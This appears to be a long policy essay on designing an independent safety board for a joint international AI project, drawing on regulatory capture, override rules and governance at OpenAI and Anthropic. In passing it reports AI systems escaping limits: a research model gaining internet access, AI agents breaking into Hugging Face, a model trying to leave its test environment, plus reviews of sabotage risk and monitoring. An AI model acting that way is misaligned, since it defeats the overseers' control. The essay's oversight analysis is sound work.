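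The commission also found that regulators had told power companies they need not plan for a long loss of power, and had then asked the companies to write the justification. The companies had lobbied against stricter rules through their trade association. They feared that new rules would force them to shut down reactors for upgrades and would help opponents who were suing to close the plants.

This evidence meets Carpenter and Moss's test fairly well. Few people would dispute that the public interest required protection against a known tsunami risk. The regulators' decisions moved away from that protection, and the commission had documents showing that the companies had worked to cause this.

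In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, led by five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, and the new law barred its staff, in principle, from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time under the new rules, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor. Although the authority was willing to refuse, it depended on the owner's data, and the review took nine years partly because the owner had rewritten some of its drilling records.

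But the separation was incomplete. By 2022, former industry ministry officials held the top posts on the authority's staff. Moving a regulator to another ministry can take a few months, but training enough specialists who have never worked for the old ministry takes much longer.

### How Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, lets employees of aircraft makers check much of their employers' work on its behalf. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and the people who design an aircraft usually know it best. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

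The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. In both crashes, a wrong reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Democratic staff of a committee of the US House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating, with an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2020). On the flight-control software, they found that:

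- MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.
- Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency.
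- The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots turned out to need simulator training.

In a Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the employees doing the FAA's work who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

The investigators blamed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture. Their best evidence had little to do with MCAS. FAA managers had sided with Boeing and overruled FAA engineers who wanted the MAX's rudder cables better protected against debris from a broken engine. The findings on MCAS mostly suggest a different problem, because officials could not have been bending the rules to allow software if they did not know how powerful it had become. Boeing had withheld that information, and they had not looked hard enough. An expert committee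 appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system more favourably, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was generally effective.

A regulator that lacks information needs its own tests and heavy penalties for concealment, while one whose managers side with the company needs different managers or different incentives. Congress tried some of each remedy in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires companies to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including later changes to systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve each company employee who does work on its behalf, and it may not delegate decisions on new critical features until it has reviewed those features itself. Supervisors who interfere with these employees face fines. The Act also ordered an expert review of safety culture, which reported in February 2024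 that Boeing's structure still left room for managers to retaliate.

An AI board will also be short of engineers, and will be tempted to let the laboratory's staff do the testing. The American rule about new critical features suggests that the laboratory can run routine tests, but the board should itself repeat any test on which the safety case depends. The laboratory should also have to return to the board if it changes the model or the model's tools after the tests, because the approval may otherwise cover a system that no longer exists.

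### What METR could and could not see

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much even a skilled and outspoken reviewer depends on the developer. Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and staff interviews for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October 2026 relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text.

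The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way to discover the mistake.

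The two versions of the same risk report also differed, more subtly, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said that AI was speeding it up "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public sentence was defensible, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out the uncertainty, which a board would most need to know.

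Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). METR's assessment, published in November, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

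Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

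Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. These ties are a reason to watch for cultural capture, but they do not prove it, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments in public. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The charter of a joint project can instead give the board a permanent right to see everything the builders see.

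Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and companies cannot easily get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. A joint project could not publish all of its evidence, because some would help rivals or hackers, but it could show all of it to a few scientists from each member state who have security clearance and no role in the project.

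Timing limits these reviews as well. On 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models, as of 15 July, might have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR had no power to stop those models. A board with that power would have acted too late if its analysis had arrived almost four months after staff began using them.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A board with its own testers and computers depends less on the builders' choice of evidence. If it reserved 2 per cent of a €10 billion cluster that lasts five years, the computers would cost €40 million a year. Sixty testers at €300,000 each would cost another €18 million. Together that is about 3 per cent of what the project spends each year on the cluster alone. Finding sixty good testers whom the laboratory has not already hired would be harder than paying for them, and giving sixty more people access to the model would increase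 the risk that spies steal it.

The members could pay the board's budget into a separate fund for five years at a time, so that no government could threaten to cut it after a refusal. But nobody can predict in 2027 how much testing a model will need in 2031. It would help to let the council raise the budget during the five years but not lower it, though members would then start with a low figure. All the members should also contribute fixed shares, so that the board does not have to please its largest funder.

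**Limits on later employment.** The charter could bar members from working for the laboratory, its contractors or its competitors for two years after they leave. Some good candidates would refuse the post unless the project paid them during that time. On a nine-seat board with one member leaving each year, two people would be on this pay at any time. Paying each of them €400,000 a year would cost €800,000 a year in total, about as much as the €10 billion cluster loses in value in three and a half hours. The senior testers need similar terms, which would cost more because there are more of them and they leave sooner.

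**Published dissents.** In February 2023 Japan's nuclear authority voted four to one for a change that would let some reactors run for more than 60 years. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said publicly that neither new science nor safety required the change. Other commissioners complained that they had been rushed, and the public learned that the decision was more doubtful than a unanimous vote would have suggested. But governments also learn how each member voted when dissents are published. The European Central Bank does not publish individual votes, partly to shield its governors from pressure at home. An AI board could publish the arguments on each side without names and give the names only to its tribunal.

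A second review team may catch what the first one missed, but only if it does its own work. Europe's regulator also approved the 737 MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA, and did not catch the fault in MCAS. An independent second review would add weeks to each decision, so the project might reserve it for the largest runs and for releases outside the project. The board should choose the reviewer, because the builders would look for a lenient one.

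None of these safeguards does much about shared outlook. The best remedy is probably to hire some people from outside AI, such as accident investigators or nuclear inspectors, who are used to distrusting confident engineers. They would need a year or more to learn enough about AI to be useful.

### Signs that something is wrong

Most signs of capture also have innocent explanations, so an auditor has to look behind them.

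| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The board never refuses | The builders submit only strong cases | How often the board sent a case back or demanded changes |
| It always waives its own conditions | The conditions proved unnecessary | Whether new evidence came before each waiver |
| Its findings arrive after the decision | It has too few staff | The dates of the analysis, the vote and the first use |
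| It overrules its technical staff, always in the builders' favour | The staff are too cautious | The staff's written advice and the board's reply |
| Its reasons repeat the builders' own text | The builders were right | Whether anyone tested the claim independently |
| Members vote as their home governments wish | The governments follow the board's evidence | Which came first, the vote or the government's position |

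How long a run of approvals should worry people can be estimated. The five-member board described earlier, needing three votes, stops 84 per cent of dangerous runs and 6 per cent of safe ones. If one run in ten is dangerous, it refuses about 14 per cent of all runs. The chance that it approves twenty in a row is

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Twenty straight approvals would be unusual for a board that was doing its job, unless the builders had learnt to fix problems before applying. If they had, the board's files should contain plenty of questions and revised safety cases.

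An auditor can also test the board directly. In 2015 undercover inspectors tried to carry fake bombs and weapons through American airport checkpoints, and the screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. Until then, the lack of incidents had looked like evidence that the screening worked. Once a year, an auditor could give the board a safety case with a serious fault planted in it. The test would take a few weeks of the board's time, and somebody would have to make sure that an approval did not start a real run.

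The auditor should report to all the member states, since reporting only to the largest would give it another means of control. Any government that loses a vote may be quick to call the board captured. Before it can use that charge to remove board members or change the rules, it should have to answer Carpenter and Moss's three questions in front of the project's tribunal. The first question will be easier to answer if the member states wrote down the acceptable risk, and the board wrote down the evidence it would require, before anyone knew which run was coming.

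## Overruling the board

Even a board that nobody has captured will sometimes refuse a run that member states badly want. The charter has to specify whether they may go ahead anyway, how many must agree, and what they must do first. Existing and proposed rules differ widely in how hard they make it to overrule the board.

| Rule | Example | What governments must do to go against the experts |
|---|---|---|
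| Advice only | The physicists who advised on the atomic bomb in 1945 | Nothing |
| A duty to answer | The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) | Publish a rejection with reasons |
| A temporary order | The draft agreement against superintelligence | Withhold approval for thirty days |
| Reversal by a large vote | The International Seabed Authority | Win two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every group of states |

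### Advice only

The four physicists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945 were Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government set up their panel partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race with the Soviet Union.

On 1 June the committee recommended dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. Ten days later seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place first. The panel considered a demonstration and reported on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman, but the petition went through the army and he probably never saw it.

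The government never had to overrule its advisers, because the four it chose agreed with it and the scientists who disagreed could not reach the president. An advisory board for a joint AI project would at least need the right to send its advice, including dissents, directly to every member government. Governments in a race could still continue the project against that advice.

### A duty to answer

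The DNFSB cannot give orders to the American nuclear weapons plants it oversees, but the secretary of energy has to answer its recommendations. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the exchange:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board issues the final recommendation and publishes it, together with the secretary's comments.
3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it publicly, in whole or in part. The board can allow up to 45 more.
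4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board either reaffirms or revises it.
5. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.

Once the secretary accepts a recommendation, the department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out. If the secretary rejected a recommendation at first and accepted it in the end, the whole process could take

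30 + 45 + 30 + 90 + 365 = 560 days,

or about eighteen months, even without extensions. The plant can keep running throughout. If the board sees an "imminent or severe threat", it also writes to the president, who decides, but the law sets no deadline for that decision. An AI project could finish several training runs in eighteen months, so a charter that copied this procedure should suspend the disputed run until the governments have answered.

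The duty to answer works mainly because a secretary who rejects a safety recommendation has to explain why to the committees that decide the department's budget. The public does not see the classified parts of the exchange, and in an AI project most of it might be secret. The charter should therefore name who will receive the reasons, such as a committee with security clearance in each member's parliament.

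Drafters should avoid copying one exception. The secretary need not carry out an accepted recommendation if the budget makes it impracticable, or if it would affect the department's ability to meet that year's nuclear stockpile requirements. The secretary only has to report this to the president and Congress. If an AI project had a similar exception for keeping up with rivals, its members could invoke it almost every time the board refused to let them proceed.

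### An order that expires

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives its experts more power, but only briefly. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, the size at which owners must place a chip cluster under monitoring, and which research is forbidden. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval.

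The draft does not specify whether one country's veto can end the change before the thirty days are up, or whether the head can issue the same order again on the thirty-first day. An urgent order might last only a few hours if a veto can end it early, and unlimited renewals would let a temporary power become permanent. A charter could let each order run for its full thirty days and allow a renewal only if the board has new evidence.

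The rule for what happens when the council cannot agree also matters. Suppose again that each of the two countries has an independent 20 per cent chance of opposing a restriction. Under the draft, the restriction lapses after thirty days if either country opposes it, which would happen 36 per cent of the time. If it stayed in force until both voted to end it, it would lapse only 4 per cent of the time.

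Thirty days may be long enough to find out why a model tried to leave its test environment, but it is probably too short if nobody knows how to show that such a model is safe. In that case, governments that want to proceed can wait out the thirty days, which would waste at most about €165 million on a €10 billion cluster.

### Reversal by a large vote

The International Seabed Authority decides who may mine the seabed beyond any country's waters. Its Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, reviews each mining plan and makes a recommendation to a Council of 36 governments. The 1994 agreement on seabed mining (reprinted in Tractatenblad, 1994) makes it very hard for the Council to reject a plan the experts support.

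For voting, the agreement divides most of the Council into four chambers. Large consumers or importers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters each have a chamber of four members. The fourth chamber consists of developing countries.

| The commission's advice | When mining can go ahead | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Unless two-thirds of those voting reject the plan, with a majority for rejection in every chamber | The plan is approved, normally after 60 days |
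| Refuse, or no advice | If two-thirds of those voting approve the plan and no chamber has a majority against | The plan is not approved |

Two governments can therefore force an approval. If 34 of the Council's 36 members vote to reject a plan but the other two sit in the same four-member chamber and vote against rejection, that chamber splits two to two and the rejection fails. An evenly split chamber also helps the miner when the commission has advised against a plan, because a tie is not a majority against approval. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), which wanted the Council to be able to stop mining, warned that two abstentions would have the same effect as two votes against rejection. That appears to be wrong, because the Council's rules of procedure, published by the International Seabed Authority, count only members who vote for or against.

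The negotiators wanted to protect companies from political refusals. According to records that Pew Charitable Trusts quotes, they agreed in 1992 that the Council should not deny access to applicants whom the commission had found qualified under the Authority's rules. This assumed that the governments would write the rules first. By 2023 they still had not written any for commercial mining, and one member state intended to sponsor an application anyway. The commission would have had to invent its own criteria, and the Council could hardly have rejected its decision.

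Some governments responded by trying to control the advice. They proposed that the Council instruct the commission not to recommend approval until there were rules. China and Norway, among others, defended the commission's independence. Pew replied that the treaty had never made the commission independent of the Council and called it an organ of the Council. The Council settled for declaring that the commission had no obligation to recommend approval or refusal. Members of an AI project could also try to control their board's advice, so a charter that makes the board's decisions hard to reverse should also forbid the council to tell the board what to decide.

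The seabed rule protects permission to mine, so a safety charter would have to reverse it. The board's refusal would stand unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in each group of states, voted within 60 days to lift it. The groups should not be too small, because in a group of four, two governments could keep a mistaken refusal in force against the wishes of everyone else.

The European Union has used a similar rule to make penalties hard to block. Since 2011, when the European Commission recommends fining a euro country for its budget deficit, the fine takes effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it within ten days. After Spain and Portugal missed their targets and pleaded for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero in July 2016, so the governments had no penalty to reject. Making a decision hard to reverse may just move the political pressure to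 the people who make it.

### Votes on genetically modified crops

The EU also has long experience of governments voting on scientific opinions. Before a company can sell a genetically modified crop there, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the crop. The Commission then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member countries vote on it. To approve or reject the draft, they need at least 55 per cent of the countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. If neither side has enough votes, a more senior committee votes. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission can decide by itself.

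This last resort became routine. The Commission reported in 2015 that it had adopted every authorisation under the 2003 rules without the support of the governments' committee. It usually followed the scientists' advice and allowed the crop into the EU as food or animal feed. The European Parliament has since passed dozens of non-binding objections.

Governments have found it easy to avoid responsibility under this procedure. If countries with 30 per cent of the population vote in favour, countries with 40 per cent vote against and the rest abstain, neither side has enough votes to decide. A minister can then oppose the crop at home and blame the Commission for approving it.

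Growing genetically modified crops in Europe has been more contentious than importing them. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed letting farmers plant an insect-resistant maize called 1507, which the food safety authority had assessed favourably. Five supported it and four abstained, including Germany. The 19 did not have enough weighted votes to reject it. The Commission had said that it would then be legally obliged to approve the maize, but it did not decide and asked the governments again in 2017, when the result was again inconclusive. A 2015 law let each country ban cultivation on its own territory without disputing the safety assessment, and 17 countries and four regions did so.

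In these votes the governments were mostly more cautious than the scientists, whereas an AI board will probably be more cautious than governments in a race. But the deadlocks still show that whoever decides when governments cannot agree will end up making many of the decisions. The charter should therefore state that the board's refusal stands if the council is deadlocked. It could also count an abstention as a vote for the board and require each government's vote to be published, so that no minister could allow an override by staying silent.

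### What an override should cost

In her 1992 article *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, the economist Susanne Lohmann explained why a government might want an override to be possible but difficult. As in Rogoff's model, the government appoints a conservative central banker, but in Lohmann's it can also overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty, which might be a hard vote or public embarrassment.

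Suppose the government cares equally about inflation and employment, while the banker gives inflation double weight. After a small shock, reaching the government's employment target would take 6 per cent inflation. The government would choose 3 per cent and the banker would choose 2. The government's loss is the sum of its squared misses on inflation and employment, which is 3² + 3² = 18 under its own choice and 2² + 4² = 20 under the banker's. Overruling the banker would therefore reduce the government's loss by 2.

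After a larger shock, reaching the target would take 12 per cent inflation. The government would choose 6 per cent, for a loss of 72 points, and the banker would choose 4 per cent, for a loss of 80. Overruling the banker would reduce the loss by 8 points. This gain is four times as large as after the small shock, although the pressure is only twice as large. If an override adds 6 points to the government's loss, the government would overrule the banker after the large shock but not after the small one.

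In Lohmann's model, the government never uses the override because the banker anticipates it. After the large shock, the banker raises inflation from 4 to about 4.3 per cent, just enough that overruling is not worth the 6-point penalty. Lohmann concluded that a government does best with a cautious banker and an override that carries some penalty, but not one so large that nobody could ever use it.

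Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to give the central bank a written directive on monetary policy, but has to publish it. No minister used this power in its first fifty years. Having to publish the directive may have deterred them, or the bank may have given way before a minister issued one. The absence of directives is consistent with either explanation.

A safety board could also give in before the council overrules it, by approving part of a run or waiving a condition. If the council never overrules the board, an auditor should check whether the board softened its refusals after governments complained.

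For a board that can only stop a run or let it proceed, the effect of the cost is easier to calculate. Let the governments' gain from proceeding be the benefit they expect minus the harm they expect, and suppose that across all the board's stops this gain is spread evenly from 0 to 10. They overrule a stop whenever the gain exceeds the cost. With a cost of 6, that happens in

(10 − 6) / 10 = 40 per cent

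of stops, and with a cost of 9 in 10 per cent. With a cost above 10 it never happens, and the board in effect has the final word.

### When a race raises the gain

This reasoning assumes that governments gain most from an override when it is most justified. That holds in Lohmann's model, where a large shock calls for a different policy. In an AI race, governments may want to proceed because a rival is close behind, but engineers are also most likely to cut tests short at that point.

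Suppose a board stops 100 runs, 80 in calm periods and 20 during a race. In calm periods, a quarter of the stopped runs are truly dangerous, and the governments' gain from a run ranges from 0 to 10. During the race, two-thirds are dangerous, and the gain ranges from 5 to 15. In either period, a dangerous run is as likely to tempt the governments as a safe one.

| Cost of an override | Calm stops overruled | Race stops overruled | Dangerous runs that proceed |
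|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 50 |
| 9 | 8 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Raising the cost of an override from 6 to 9 halves the number of dangerous runs that proceed. It prevents three-quarters of overrides in calm periods but only a third of those in a race. As a result, half of the remaining overrides release a dangerous run, compared with 40 per cent before.

Requiring a large majority has the same weakness. If each of nine governments has a 50 per cent chance of wanting an override in a calm period, and they decide independently, at least six of them will want it 25 per cent of the time. If a race raises each government's chance to 80 per cent, at least six will want it 91 per cent of the time. Requiring eight votes would cut these figures to 2 and 44 per cent.

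A compulsory delay works better because governments lose more by waiting when they are in a hurry. Suppose a four-week wait does not reduce the gain in a calm period but reduces it by 40 per cent in a race. Gains in a race then shrink from 5–15 to 3–9. If governments also lose 9 by overruling the board, they would still overrule one calm stop in ten but none in a race. The four weeks should begin only when the board has given its reasons. Otherwise the council could start the wait in advance for every run.

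However, governments in a race are sometimes right to hurry, for example when the next model would help repair security flaws that attackers are already using. The charter could let the board shorten the delay if it agrees there is an emergency, even if it still thinks the run is too risky to approve. The board would then judge the urgency of the decision separately from the safety of the run.

The charter could also require more votes to overrule a refusal when the board thinks the possible harm is irreversible. The board would be tempted to describe every danger that way, so the charter might apply the higher threshold only if the board is unanimous.

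### Ways around the board

Governments that find it too difficult to override the board can try to get the same result more easily by dismissing its members, ending its funding, rewriting its charter or moving the work elsewhere.

**Cutting funds.** In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, by withdrawing the office's funding, but never repealed the law that created it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make this even easier. Its council adopts the technical body's budget by consensus, so either the United States or China could leave the inspectors without a budget by refusing to agree. A charter can prevent this by continuing the previous budget until the council adopts a new one. The EU has such a rule, which releases a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

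If overruling the board takes two-thirds of the votes but changing that rule takes only half, members with half the votes can change the rule and then overrule the board. The Seabed Authority came close to this mistake. Its Council can amend its own rules of procedure by a simple majority, according to the International Seabed Authority, and those rules include the special vote needed to reject mining plans. But the 1994 agreement also requires that vote, so deleting the rule would not free the Council from it. Similar questions arise inside companies. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, can change the trust that helps choose its directors. An AI project's charter should make amending the board's powers at least as hard as overruling the board, and later amendments should not apply to any run the board has already refused.

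A member that withdraws from the project can take its money, its researchers and whatever they have learned. The ITER treaty does not let the host side withdraw, and the other members could leave only after the treaty had been in force for ten years. Ten years is a very long time in AI, and few governments would accept such a term. A charter could instead require a year's notice, keep the board's refusals binding on the departing member during that year, and bar it from taking copies of the project's models.

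Companies can also go around an international body with the help of a country that never joined. The United States signed the 1994 seabed agreement but did not ratify it. In April 2025 the president ordered American agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed under domestic law, including beyond national waters, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority, soon applied for American permits. The permits would cover many of the same areas, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

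The Authority's Council asked its expert commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. Two of the company's subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, then took the Authority to the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber issued interim orders in July 2026 but has not yet decided the dispute. Meanwhile, the Authority extended one subsidiary's exploration contract by five years. The company expects the American decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

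A company helping build a joint project's models could take a training run that the board had refused to a country outside the project. The members could make their contractors promise not to do this and refuse to sell chips to any that broke the promise. They could also promise one another not to license such a run at home. But the host country would not have signed the charter, so it would have no duty to respect the board's refusal.

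## What safety committees and trusts at AI companies show

No group of governments has yet given an expert board the power to stop an AI project, but two companies have tried something similar. OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt a release, and Anthropic has a trust that chooses most of its directors. The owners of both companies accepted limits on their power before they knew what they would be giving up, much as the member states of a joint project would.

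### Four days at OpenAI

In 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI's business. The charity's six directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. On 17 November four of the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they could not make employees stay. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

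A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. The directors also gave staff very little explanation. A clearly explained refusal to release a dangerous model might have won more support.

A joint project's researchers could leave just as quickly if one member state offered to hire them all. Member states' promise not to license a refused run at home would matter most then, because it would prevent the researchers from restarting the run after they moved.

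OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board, which also reviewed releases, is an even closer precedent for a joint project. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this to the New York Times, then confirmed it in 2024 and said the board had approved the tests afterwards. Microsoft could go ahead without anyone's help because it had its own access to the model and its own customers. A member state with a copy of a joint project's model could also act alone.

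### A committee that can halt a release

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its members. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI said that it could delay a release. A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, had the power to go to court over this. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the change, on terms that included these:

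- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits.
- The committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see its information on safety.
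- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

On paper, OpenAI's safety committee is closer to an expert board than anything else at an AI company. It can act before a rule is broken, and public officials are monitoring whether OpenAI preserves its powers.

The terms still leave two gaps that a charter should close. The foundation needed only two directors who did not also sit on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company could also be running it. The equivalent in a joint project would be letting council members fill most of the seats on the expert board. The terms also mention halting releases but not training runs, although a model can do harm during testing.

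In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. He is an AI safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI and helped to develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he gave a subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, putting it at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. A 4 per cent annual risk is 400 times the American benchmark for serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core, and such a loss of control would do far more harm.

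These views may not lead Christiano to refuse everything, because the risk he describes comes from the whole industry and one committee can halt only one company's models. He does not think the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable. He thinks that reducing it enough would take coordination within and between countries, although a developer can do a lot by itself, including slowing down. A joint project's board would have the same problem if the project had rivals, because each refusal would remove only the project's own contribution to the risk.

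### Who stopped OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI paused or held back its own work three times in the months around Christiano's appointment. It paused some training in August after a security incident. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

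OpenAI announced these decisions as a company, so it is unclear whether the committee ordered any of them, recommended them or heard about them afterwards. The three decisions are good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept delays and lost sales for safety, but weak evidence about the committee, whose power matters only when management disagrees with it. A joint project could avoid this uncertainty by stating in every announcement of a pause which body ordered it.

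A committee also needs people who will tell it about problems. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information.

Korbak and colleagues gave their own account in the letter to the committee and two other safety bodies at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR while OpenAI investigated how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to the letter, the rules for such contacts were still being developed at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people could check it for signs of trouble. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work. Wang had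 access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's.

Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without seeing the investigation. Either way, the committee depends for information on employees whom management can dismiss. If employees are unsure which conversations are allowed, the committee may hear only what management passes on. A joint project's charter could give everyone who works there the right to share any information with the board and the reviewers it appoints. It could also require the laboratory to get the board's consent before dismissing anyone who worked on a safety case the board is still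 considering.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer than OpenAI. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who hold no shares in the company (Anthropic, 2026). The trust itself holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove most of the directors.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, describes another special share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the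 share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders together own only about a tenth of Anthropic.

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats but fully controls only three, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

| Seats | Who fills them | Can the trust remove the director by itself? |
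|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Yes |
| 1 | The trust, if the board's nominating committee agrees | Not without alleging misconduct |
| 3 | The shareholders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes held by the founders | No |

If Anthropic's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for its fourth director, the employees vote on it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Ortutay reports that the founders are likely to control the committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt a company controlled by a single shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the trust's power over the board, and has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026). Amodei is one of the founders, so the trust's power has allowed a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its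 fourth director.

In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors it had chosen and three it had not. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says that under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie. Under that rule, with one seat empty, the trust's directors could not have stopped anything the other three wanted.

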